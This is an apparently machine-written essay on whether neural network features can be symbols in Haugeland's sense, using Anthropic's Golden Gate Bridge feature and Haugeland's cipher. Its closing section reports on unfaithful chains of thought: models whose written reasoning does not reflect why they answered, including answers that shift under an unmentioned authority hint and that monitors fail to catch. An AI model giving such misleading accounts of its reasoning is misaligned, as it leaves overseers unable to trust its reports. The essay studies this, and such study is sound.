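# Haugeland's symbols in neural networks, and whether interpretability can require them

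## What a neural network represents and what interpretability looks for

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a very large arithmetic procedure whose constants come from training. Between input and output, it produces long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that works from these numbers, try to break them into units, find out what each unit stands for and trace how the units together produce the network's behaviour. They would like units that a person can read and check one at a time, like words. On the philosopher John Haugeland's strict account, such a unit would have to be a token of a perfectly definite type that formal rules manipulate and an interpretation gives a meaning. It is far from obvious that anything inside a neural network fits this account.

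One unit, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), has become the standard example. Researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model the company offered to the public at the time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's inner numbers from a few entries of a large dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. Entry 31,164,353 responded most strongly to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers labelled it "Golden Gate Bridge".

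There is good evidence for the label. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and each time this entry had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that neurons combine into features as letters combine into words, and that features combine into internal states as words combine into sentences.

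If a model's inner state is like a page of text, a researcher can scan it for "Golden Gate Bridge" as one scans a page for the phrase. But a word is either on the page or not, and printing it in paler ink doesn't make it a different word, whereas the bridge feature can be active to different degrees. It responds strongly to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues found that it also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. We can't tell from the label whether the feature is one unit with the same meaning at every strength.

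### From text to activation vectors

Claude is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Software splits its input into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then looks up each text token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that word or piece during training. "The Golden Gate Bridge" might become four text tokens and therefore four lists of numbers, one for each position.

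The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at its position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call these running vectors the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at "Bridge" can reflect the "Golden" and "Gate" before it. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately.

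In symbols, let hₙ stand for the running vectors after layer n. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁) + MLPₙ(h′ₙ), where h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

Layers only add to the running vector, so at any depth it is the original embedding plus the sum of what the layers have contributed so far. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a score for every text token that might come next. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers. It could predict the next token only from the present one, which is enough to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but not much else. Anything more that a language model does depends on what its layers add to the vector.

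An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one position, for instance at "Bridge" halfway through the network. Elhage and colleagues say it has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that no single number in the running vector has special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that connect it to the layers, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect one particular number, such as the five-hundredth, to represent the bridge and nothing else.

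A network might represent a bridge with a direction, which is a line through the space of possible activation vectors. One can measure how far a given vector extends along it. For example, in a three-dimensional space, the activation vector (2, 1, 2) extends 2.8 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), because multiplying the entries pairwise and adding gives 1.2 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.8. If this direction represents the bridge, 2.8 measures how strongly the vector represents it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode properties in this way. Since directions can overlap slightly, a space may have room for many more of them than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Barez and colleagues regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list several counterexamples.

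Researchers call a candidate unit of representation a feature. In practice, a feature is usually a direction that somebody has tied to a describable property, as Templeton and colleagues tied theirs to the bridge, but published definitions differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors and need not match any human concept. Barez and colleagues don't mention indivisibility and define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. The bridge direction may well meet this second definition, but nobody has established that it has no independent parts, which the first definition requires.

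Researchers use two tools to connect directions with properties. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activation vectors. Given the vectors from a thousand sentences about the bridge and a thousand about other things, it learns a weighting of the numbers that separates the two groups. When a probe succeeds, the information is in the vectors, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation vector to see what happens to the output. In the toy space, adding ten times the bridge direction turns (2, 1, 2) into (8, 1, 10) and raises the reading from 2.8 to 12.8.

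Templeton and colleagues held a model's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then made a version with the feature amplified available online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, that version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Another experiment from the same work is less famous but more informative. One feature responded to the names of computer functions that add numbers. The researchers held this feature at five times its maximum activation and gave the model a function that multiplies its two inputs, with 1 and 2 as the inputs. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum. A fixation on a bridge is a crude effect that many disturbances might produce, but the answer 3 is what one would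 expect if later layers treat this particular state as standing for addition.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a map of San Francisco, a line of ink is the vehicle and the bridge it represents is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, urge interpretability researchers to adopt the distinction because the field uses the word "feature" for both. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from the founding papers. In one paper, features "are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but the same paper also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs.

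Saying that a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge involves two claims. The first is that the network has some state, the vehicle, that recurs and affects its processing. The second is that this state stands for the bridge, rather than for suspension bridges, San Francisco, or the words "Golden Gate". Researchers may find a state that the network does use but misidentify what it stands for, or they may be right that the network represents something but wrong about where. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. A single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the same model may also encode refusal, so a researcher who has found the direction may have missed others. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we should not expect a single answer about vehicles, since a network may contain several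 kinds in several formats.

The harder half is content, or what a state stands for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recall why the philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the obvious proposal that a state stands for whatever causes it. Suppose that seeing a dog always causes a certain brain state, and that seeing a horse in bad light causes it too. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that its response to the horse is a mistake. But if a state stands for whatever causes it, this one means "dog or horse in bad light", and mistakes become impossible. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlations alone cannot solve it, because the state correlates with horses in bad light as well as with dogs.

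The weak responses of the bridge feature raise the same problem. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for them. The strength of a response may reflect the model's confidence that the input concerns the bridge, or it may reflect how central an example is. In both cases the direction is a sound vehicle whose content comes in degrees. Overlap with other directions may instead cause interference, which would make the response to another landmark an error, as in the horse example. The autoencoder may also have separated the features badly, in which case the researchers have not yet identified the vehicle. Or the label may be slightly wrong. The record of what activates the feature is the same under all of these explanations, so researchers cannot use it to choose between them.

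How much this matters depends on what the feature is used for. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand of the feature's activations for relevance to the bridge, on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations scored high. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response by another interpretability researcher, points out that by the same scoring, the median text that activates the feature at all is irrelevant to the bridge, and the label fits well in fewer than a tenth of cases (an estimate by eye from the published graph). The team's defence is that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour, which is a fair answer if the feature is used to steer the model but does not help if it is used as an alarm. The response gives the example of shutting a system down whenever its "code error" feature fires. This would cause constant false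 alarms, while a higher threshold would let some real errors through. The interventions also reveal little about what the feature does when it is weakly active, since they set it to ten times its highest observed value.

A state needs more than a correlation with something to represent it. Landau and Keren follow the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a detailed version of this view, with four conditions that together suffice. A state R represents z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The standard measure of the information R carries about z is I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H is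 entropy, the average surprise in observing a variable. R meets the information condition if knowing z makes R even slightly less surprising on average.

Almost everything passes that test, which is why Yetman needs the other conditions. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the printer's. A traveller uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman thinks machine learning researchers now use "representation" so loosely that any causal intermediary between input and output counts as one. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned criteria of this sort into guidance for experiments. Williams and colleagues cite the paper's finding that a well-known intervention technique cannot distinguish the content under test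 from confounding content.

The bridge feature meets Yetman's conditions fairly well. When it is strongly active, the bridge is almost certainly under discussion, and changing it changes what the model writes in ways related to the bridge. The feature plausibly represents the bridge or something close to it, though Yetman leaves open whether such contents concern the world or only text about the world.

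None of the four conditions, however, requires a definite type or a rule that applies to it. The height of the liquid in a thermostat's thermometer carries information about a room's temperature and switches the heating on and off, but it is not a symbol in the way a word is. A network can likewise represent the bridge without containing a symbol for it.

### Two questions

Whether neural networks contain symbols in Haugeland's sense is an empirical question, and it concerns the activations themselves as much as what they represent. The answer depends on whether activations fall into definite kinds or shade into one another, whether those kinds form a settled vocabulary, whether the network combines them by rule, and whether each kind keeps its meaning across contexts. It may differ between networks, or between parts of the same network.

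Measurements of existing networks cannot by themselves settle whether interpretability research may assume or require wordlike units. A researcher who builds a method that can only return such units assumes that networks contain them. A reviewer who marks a method down for not returning them makes them a standard. A regulator or developer could go further and demand networks built to have them. Each of these steps needs its own justification.

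Williams and colleagues doubt the assumption behind the first two, that a network has one true decomposition which good methods will uncover. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and no single level counts as the mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that a decomposition of a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, symbols are not a default requirement, but they could still be required for a particular purpose, perhaps for an alarm that must not go off by mistake.

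The two questions can also have different answers. Even if present networks hold no symbols, it may be reasonable to ask for networks that do, provided that building them is practical. People may also be unable to read the symbols in present networks, if there are any. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses consistently but that humans have no natural way to describe. A vocabulary of such concepts could satisfy all of Haugeland's conditions even though researchers couldn't label them.

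## What Haugeland meant by a symbol

Haugeland set out his conditions in *Semantic engines* (1981) while explaining what a computer is. He described it as an automatic formal system, roughly a game that plays itself, and added that people can interpret the game's pieces as standing for things. A symbol is a piece that has such a meaning. He developed the account in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), where he also coined the name "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" for research that tried to build minds out of symbols.

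### Pegs and dominoes

A formal system is like a game in which players move tokens according to rules. To define one, you specify what the tokens are, what position they start in, and which moves the rules allow in each position. "Token" has a wider sense here than in "text token", since a chess piece is also a token.

Haugeland's first example is peg solitaire. The board has 33 holes in the shape of a cross, with a peg in every hole except the centre one. A peg may jump over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole, and the player then removes the peg it jumped over. No other move is legal. The player wins by leaving a single peg in the centre hole.

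Nothing outside the game affects it. The player can ignore the weather, and also the colour, size and price of the pegs, because they don't change which moves are legal. There are no borderline cases of a peg being in a hole, and checking whether a move is legal takes a finite number of steps. In the 1981 essay, "digital" means having these properties, and all formal systems are digital.

Two games that look quite different can be essentially the same, because so little matters to a formal system. Marbles would do as well as pegs, and so would helicopters on a big enough board. Haugeland also describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter from A to G and a numeral from 1 to 7. D4 begins in the finish basket and the rest begin in the start basket. The aim is to get D4 into the start basket and all the others into the finish basket. Each move switches three consecutive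 dominoes, such as D2, D3 and D4, or B4, C4 and D4, to their opposite baskets. Before the move, the middle domino and one of its neighbours must be in the start basket and the other neighbour in the finish basket.

This game is peg solitaire in another form. The letter stands for a row of the board and the numeral for a column, so D4 is the centre hole, and a domino in the start basket stands for a peg in its hole. Switching D2, D3 and D4 then empties two holes and fills the centre, just as when the peg at D2 jumps over the one at D3. Every position in one game has exactly one counterpart in the other, the starting positions correspond, and whenever a player can get from one position to another in one game, the corresponding step is possible in the other. Haugeland calls this formal equivalence.

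In more complicated games the tokens come in several types. A chess player starts with sixteen pieces of six types, and a piece's legal moves depend on its type. In some sets every pawn is a different figure, but they are all pawns because the same rules govern their moves. For Haugeland, two tokens belong to one type if the same rules apply to both in the same circumstances. A researcher therefore can't tell whether two activation vectors in a neural network belong to one type just by comparing them, because that depends on what the later layers do with them.

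Haugeland remarks in a note that the number of token types is not a deep property of a formal system. Peg solitaire, for example, has one type of token and 33 places to put it, while the domino version of the game has 33 types and two places. The number of symbols reported in a network may therefore depend as much on the chosen description as on the network.

### Chips and sand

The 1985 book has a more practical definition of "digital", which Indiana University's *Some quotes from John Haugeland's 'Artificial Intelligence'* reproduces. A digital system is a set of "positive and reliable techniques" for producing and re-identifying tokens of types specified in advance. A positive technique can succeed perfectly, and a reliable one nearly always succeeds. In the book, "writing" tokens includes any manipulation that changes the position, such as moving a chess piece. "Reading" them only means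 telling them apart by type and position, and does not imply understanding.

Haugeland imagines poker players who bet with blue, red and white chips worth a hundred, ten and one units. In another game, players bet with tablespoons of blue, red and white sand of the same values. He grants that sand has an advantage, since a player can bet half a unit with half a spoonful of white. But a player with chips can bet exactly 13 units, and a player with sand can't, even with the finest instruments. The problem gets worse with larger bets. If measurements of sand are off by up to 2 percent, then in a bet of 613 units, the error on the six blue spoonfuls can be as much as 12 units. That is four times the value of the three white spoonfuls, so there is no point in adding them. In a long chain of components, a small error in one can cause a larger error in the next, so definite tokens become more valuable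 as systems become more complicated.

A digital system can still have parts that vary continuously. Lavagnino's *Digital and Analog Texts* gives the example of hard disks, using figures from Peter Gutmann's work on erasing them. When a drive writes a one over an old zero, the result is closer to 0.95, and when it writes a one over an old one, closer to 1.05. The drive's normal circuitry reads both as ones. Someone with special equipment can measure the difference and recover the old data, but the difference has no effect on what the computer does. Computer circuits also push voltages towards a high or low extreme, away from the middle range where one value might be mistaken for the other.

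A network whose activations are continuous numbers may still contain definite types. Haugeland points out that one physical object can be several machines at different levels of description. Quantities that vary smoothly at one level may make up definite tokens at another. Whether they do depends on whether the rest of the network treats a range of values as a single value, as a disk drive does, or responds to differences within the range.

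Haigh argues in *Defining Digitalities I* that being digital depends on a person or machine reading an object as encoding symbols from a finite set, and is not a feature of the object itself. Lavagnino mentions the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a clock dial, whose hands can point in any direction but which we often read only to the full minute. A researcher could likewise round off a network's activations and call the result digital. This would show that the researcher can read the activations that way. To show that the network has definite types, one would have to show that its own later layers also read them that way.

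Lavagnino also thinks that the distinction between digital and analog is less useful for systems that nobody designed. Haugeland called "digital" a "mundane engineering notion", and engineers decide in advance which differences in a circuit will count. No one makes that decision for the activations of a trained network. Speech may be similar. According to a commentary alongside the Indiana University quotations, linguists rely only on their own intuitions when they treat the sounds of speech as formal tokens that speakers store and read essentially without error. Researchers could easily make the same mistake about a network that produces text.

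### The two lives of a token

Chess pieces are formal tokens but not symbols, because they don't stand for anything outside the game. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in a draft *Review of John Haugland's 'Artificial Intelligence'* (1987), objected that the chess champion Capablanca "succeeded in interpreting chess" at the age of three. But an interpretation in Haugeland's sense is a regular, systematic specification of what all the tokens of a system mean, and it connects them to things outside the system. Learning what chess pieces do doesn't connect them to anything outside the game.

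Formal tokens can therefore lead two lives, as Haugeland puts it. In their syntactic life they are meaningless markers that move by the rules of a self-contained game. In their semantic life they have meanings and may be true or false. It is not obvious how a machine could combine the two. If something in the machine attends to the tokens' meanings, it must already understand them, so we have assumed the understanding we wanted to explain. But if nothing attends to the meanings, it is hard to see how the machine could be reasoning, since what is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean, as Haugeland points out in the 1985 book.

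Logic and mathematics offer a solution. For example, one rule of algebra lets us cancel the same addend on both sides of an equation. Given "x + 3 = 7 + 3", a machine that follows this rule will write "x = 7". It only has to check that the same marks occur in the right places, without any idea of what a number is. Whenever the original equation is true, the new one is too, so the rule is called truth-preserving. A careless version that cancelled a final 3 along with whatever sign came before it would not be truth-preserving, because it would turn the true equation "2 × 3 = 3 + 3" into the false equation "2 = 3". Even the proper rule gives a false result if it starts from a false equation such as "5 + 3 = 7 + 3".

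If the starting tokens are true and the rules preserve truth, every token the machine adds will also be true, even though the machine doesn't use the tokens' meanings. In Haugeland's phrase, "the semantics will take care of itself". He calls such a machine a semantic engine, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It won't necessarily produce every truth, since Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system for arithmetic will always leave some truths unproved.

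The cancellation rule works for any equation with a matching addend, including equations nobody has written down, because equations have parts. Haugeland describes algebra as two games, one on top of the other. In the lower game, the tokens are letters and signs, and a legal position is a well-formed formula. In the upper game, each whole formula is a token, and a move adds a formula to the list. There are indefinitely many formulas, so the upper game has indefinitely many types of token. A finite number of rules is still enough because the rules apply to formulas by their structure.

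### A cipher with over a trillion readings

Haugeland asks us to imagine finding a machine that prints lines of ordinary numerals and arithmetical signs, such as "= 5 = 1 ÷". Read in the usual way, the lines are gibberish, or "arithmetic salad". But as formal tokens, the numerals and signs are only marks, and "1" need not mean one. There are fifteen different marks: ten numerals, four signs for operations and the equals sign. If each mark takes one of the fifteen usual meanings and no two marks share a meaning, there are 15! = 1,307,674,368,000 possible schemes, of which Haugeland tries two.

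| Mark | False scheme | True scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equals | equals |
| 2 | plus | divided by |
| 3 | minus | times |
| 4 | times | minus |
| 5 | divided by | plus |
| 6 | zero | zero |
| 7 | one | nine |
| 8 | two | eight |
| 9 | three | seven |
| 0 | four | six |
| + | five | five |
| − | six | four |
| × | seven | three |
| ÷ | eight | two |
| = | nine | one |

The machine has printed six lines, and each scheme translates all of them.

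| Printed line | Under the false scheme | Under the true scheme |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| + 1 − 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = 6 1 = 0 4 0 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Both schemes turn every line into something that looks like an equation because they agree that "1" is the equals sign, the marks from "2" to "5" are operations, and the other ten marks are digits. About 87 million schemes (4! × 10!) divide up the marks this way, and all of them produce lines shaped like equations, apart from an occasional number that begins with a zero. So a codebreaker who has worked out the grammar of the output has eliminated nearly all of the 1.3 trillion schemes, but still doesn't know what any of the digits mean.

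Haugeland prefers the true scheme because of how it interprets the output as a whole, not because of anything in the marks themselves. Schemes that make all the lines true are very rare, so finding one is remarkable. The true scheme also lets us draw conclusions about numbers from the machine's output, and about the output from what we know of numbers. Suppose the machine has printed "7 4 0 1" and is about to print one more mark. Under the true scheme this means "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be "×", which means three. Under the false scheme it means "1 × 4 =", which doesn't help us predict the next mark, because that scheme's equations come out randomly false. But Haugeland's main reason is that to interpret something is to make sense of it. A reading can still make sense if it contains an occasional falsehood, but not if it is constantly and randomly false, so the false scheme isn't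 really an interpretation.

Six lines are not quite enough to establish the true scheme, although Haugeland doesn't mention this. If we swap two of its entries, so that "0" means five and "+" means six, the only two lines containing either mark become 6 = 4 + 7 − 5 and 10 = 15 − 5. Both are true, and the other four lines don't change. The two schemes differ on the unfinished line, which becomes "9 − 5 =" under the altered scheme, so that scheme predicts the mark for four. A scheme can therefore make sense of every line so far and still be wrong about particular tokens, and finding out requires checking cases where rival schemes predict something else. Labels for features can be wrong in the same way, because researchers check them against a limited sample of activations.

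One also can't check the meaning of a single mark in isolation. The line "9 = 27 ÷ 3" is evidence that "7" means nine only if the scheme is also right about the other marks in the line. By this standard, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is only one entry in an interpretation. The full interpretation would have to cover every feature in the dictionary, and the test would be whether it makes sense, as a whole, of what the network does.

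Even a full table of meanings may not be enough, since an interpretation must also specify how the meanings combine. The Open University's teaching text *Interpreted automatic formal systems* has a version of the cipher in which the tokens are letters. In one example, the system starts with "bkfnb" and adds "b", which means 3 + 6/3 = 3 under the text's correct scheme. This is true if one works strictly from left to right, as some simple calculators do. By the usual convention, division comes first and the answer is 5, so the line is false under the same table.

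### Meanings from outside

Outside logic and mathematics, truth is only one of the things that matter. Questions, commands and jokes are neither true nor false. Here Haugeland uses a vaguer test: whether a system's outputs make reasonable sense given its earlier inputs and outputs. If someone asks it for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is false but makes more sense than a remark about mustard. As rough requirements, he suggests that the system should draw obvious conclusions, remove conflicts among its tokens, and not issue commands it has no authority to give. Tokens it adds in response to its surroundings should also generally be correct as reports. If a system adds a certain token whenever a rabbit runs by, and we read the token as "Lo, a flaming giraffe", we have probably misread it.

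This gives a partial answer to the disjunction problem. If a state we read as "dog" occasionally occurs in response to a horse in bad light, while the rest of the system's behaviour makes sense on that reading, we can say the system made an error. If this happens all the time, we should change the reading. The answer is only partial because the test is loose. Haugeland knew of no satisfactory account of what it is to make sense, and he thought this was one of the deepest problems facing cognitive science.

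The way a system works limits what its symbols can mean, so it is too simple to say, as people sometimes do, that symbols mean whatever we decide they mean. The Open University text comes close to saying this with its example of a weather program that stores a value at memory location F734CD61. For the machine the value is just a token, but for the program's users it stands for the air pressure at a certain spot on the Earth's surface. That meaning does come from outside the machine, but the users couldn't decide that the value stood for the price of wheat, because the program's outputs would then be nonsense.

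Meanings are still arbitrary in one sense, because whoever built the cipher machine could have chosen any mark for nine. But given the machine as it is, a reader can't choose to have "7" mean two. In a passage that McCarthy's *Review of John Haugland's 'Artificial Intelligence'* quotes, the 1985 book lists "arbitrary basic meanings" as one of two crucial features of a symbolic system. The other is compositionality, which means that the meaning of a compound depends on its parts and how they fit together.

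Haugeland calls meaning derivative if it comes from something else that already has meaning, as with writing and smoke signals. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he said he introduced the contrast between derivative and original meaning partly to question the assumption that only minds have the original kind. A symbol can have purely derivative meaning, so finding symbols in a neural network does not show that the network understands them.

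### Three ways for a meaning to be fixed

When researchers say that a unit should have a fixed meaning, they may mean that it has the same meaning in every context. Haugeland's account supports this. The true scheme uses one table for all six lines. If we could change the table from line to line, we could easily make each line true, so their truth would be no evidence for the reading. But a token's contribution can still vary by rule. In the cipher, "=" always means one, yet it contributes ten to the number 12 because of its position. In algebra, "x" may stand for different numbers in different problems.

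Ordinary words often have no such rule. In the Pagondiotis interview, Haugeland recalls Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's example "The box was in the pen". The pen is presumably a playpen, since boxes don't fit into fountain pens. But if the sentence before it is "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. A unit like this would have no fixed meaning across contexts, even if people could usually work out what it meant.

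A meaning may also be fixed across the parts of a system that use it. Haugeland does not discuss this separately, but it follows from his description of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. The machine has storage bins that hold one token each and several execution units, each with its own rule for handling the token it finds. Two units may respond to a "7" differently, but both have to identify it as a "7", and an interpretation of the whole system gives it one meaning for both. If one layer of a network used a direction as a sign of the Golden Gate Bridge and another layer used it as a sign of something unrelated, the direction would not have a fixed meaning in this sense.

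Haugeland's definition doesn't require a symbol to mean the same thing in different systems. In ordinary arithmetic "1" means one, and in the cipher it means equals, yet both are symbol systems. Two neural networks could each consist entirely of Haugeland symbols and have none in common, so a label that researchers established in one model may not apply to the next.

### Looser and stricter notions

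Some definitions of a symbol require less than Haugeland's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, based their work on the idea of a physical symbol system, which they presented in their Turing Award lecture (Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*). UMass Boston's *Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry* quotes and explains their definition, in which symbols are physical patterns that can be components of larger expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Designation therefore depends on what the system can do, whereas Haugeland starts from a reader who tries to make sense of the tokens. Newell and Simon also use "interpretation" differently. In their sense, the system itself interprets an expression when it carries out a process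 that the expression designates, as a computer does when it runs a program.

*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) revises their idea to include neural networks. It counts each node of an ordinary network as a "hybrid symbol", even though a single node doesn't designate anything, and counts patterns over many nodes as structures of these symbols. Every neural network contains symbols under this definition, so saying that a particular network contains them doesn't distinguish it from any other.

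Beyond Haugeland's conditions, some theorists require a system's symbols to have meaning for the system itself, not just for the people who interpret it. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could come to have such meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would go from one string of characters to another without learning what any of them meant. One proposal is to connect some elementary symbols to the world through learned detectors, and neural networks are natural candidates for learning them. If "horse" and "stripes" have detectors, "zebra" can get its meaning from those two symbols. The tokens in a pocket calculator meet Haugeland's conditions without any such grounding. A horse detector, however, need not be a symbol, just as the thermometer in a thermostat is not one.

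Haugeland did not claim that intelligence requires symbols. He told Pagondiotis that the attempt to build minds by symbol manipulation had turned out to be misguided, above all because it couldn't deal with perception and skill, and in other work he treated distributed representation as a kind of its own. His account can tell us what it would take for a network to contain symbols, but it gives no reason to expect them there. For a unit in a network to be a Haugeland symbol, the following must hold:

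1. The unit belongs to a definite type. The network can produce it and identify it again with complete success, and there are no borderline cases between types.
2. The rules that apply to the unit respond only to its type and position. If two tokens of one type differ in some other way, for instance in strength, the difference has no effect on what the network does next.
3. The unit combines with others systematically. A limited number of rules covers an unlimited number of compounds, and what a compound means depends on its parts and their arrangement.
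4. One interpretation covers all the units and makes sense of the network's behaviour as a whole. It holds in every context and for every part of the network that uses them, but it need not hold for any other network.

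## Numbers, text and written reasoning as symbols

A language model clearly contains Haugeland symbols at two levels of description. The computer that runs it works on binary codes that stand for numbers, and the model as a whole takes in and produces text. Whether the activation vectors between these two levels are also symbols is disputed.

Haugeland pointed out that a computer can be several machines at once, because its hardware can imitate another machine with different tokens and rules, and that machine can imitate a third. A computer that plays peg solitaire manipulates bits at one level, but at another level its tokens are pegs, and the rules for moving them probably don't mention numbers. So Haugeland called it foolish to say that computers only shuffle ones and zeros. Computers do shuffle ones and zeros, but the machine one cares about may be several levels above the bits.

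### Numbers in the computer

Computers store activations as floating-point numbers. One common format, bfloat16, uses sixteen bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent code e and seven for a fraction code f. An ordinary positive number has the value (1 + f/128) × 2^(e − 127). The reading of 2.8 in the toy bridge example falls between two adjacent values, 2.796875 and 2.8125. The nearer is 2.796875, which has e = 128 and f = 51.

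These codes meet all of Haugeland's conditions. There are 65,536 of them, and the hardware copies and recognises them with almost no errors. What the hardware does with a code depends only on the pattern of bits. The value of a code depends systematically on its parts, and one interpretation makes sense of everything the hardware does with the codes. For example, given the codes for two and three, the hardware's multiplication circuit produces the code for six. If the exact result of a calculation has no code, the circuit rounds it by a fixed rule.

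As stored numbers, activations come in definite types, but it doesn't follow that what they represent does too. Haugeland describes how a computer can simulate an architect's scale model by calculating the paths of light rays at, say, one-inch intervals. The simulation is digital, but the shadows on the building still move smoothly across the walls as the sun moves. In the same way, a computer may store the strength of a bridge feature in steps of 1/64 while the later layers respond to it as a quantity that varies smoothly.

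An auditor who reads the codes also learns nothing about bridges or lies, because the codes stand for numbers and would stand for the same numbers in a payroll program. Rotating a model's activation space, as Elhage and colleagues describe, would change almost every number in its running vectors, but the model would write the same text, apart from small rounding effects. So anything both the original and rotated models represent must be found at a higher level than the individual numbers.

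### Text tokens

Text tokens are digital too. The model starts from exactly the same embedding every time it receives "Bridge". At the output, software uses the network's scores to choose the next text token, usually at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The scores vary continuously, but the choice always produces one definite token.

At this level, a language model looks a lot like a formal system that makes its own moves. The position is the text so far, and each move adds a text token. Haugeland suggests thinking of such a machine as two smaller machines, one that generates the legal moves and one that chooses among them. A chess player typically has 30 to 35 legal moves, which are easy to list. Choosing well among them is much harder, and Haugeland calls this the control problem. In a language model, any text token may follow any other, so generating the legal moves is trivial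 and only the choice matters. A transcript records every choice the model made, but not the activations it used to make them.

Text tokens get their meanings from ordinary language. If a model writes "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937", we read the sentence as English, and this reading passes Haugeland's test because most of what the model writes makes reasonable sense as English. Some text tokens are fragments of words with no meaning of their own, but the same is true of the letters in a printed book. Words with several senses, like "pen", are a bigger problem, because symbols are required to have a fixed meaning across contexts and no simple rule determines which sense applies. Text tokens are symbols to the same extent as written words, and that is enough for people to read them.

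### Reasoning in writing

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often a long one, before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain can store intermediate results, much as a Turing machine's tape does. If a model's reasoning took place in these sentences, an auditor could follow it by reading them and would have less need to find symbols in the activations.

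A chain of thought differs from a derivation in algebra, even where it looks like one. Anyone can check a step in algebra from the marks on the page alone, but in a language model the whole network runs between one text token and the next, with access to everything in the prompt. If a model writes "This enzyme needs zinc, so the answer is B", the sentence may be good biochemistry even if the model chose B for another reason.

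We can read such a sentence as a claim about enzymes or as a report of how the model arrived at B. Haugeland's standard for reports is that they should generally be correct. If the model often arrives at its answers in some other way, we are wrong to read its sentences as reports, although they may still be good claims about enzymes.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect some behaviour of interest. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence from inside a model and success at monitoring can each occur without the other. They studied three open-weight models. When the models reasoned about security vulnerabilities, probes and interventions gave evidence of internal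 states that influenced the result, but a monitor did no better than one that always guessed the most common category, even though it had the reference answer. When the models answered factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

### Hints that go unmentioned

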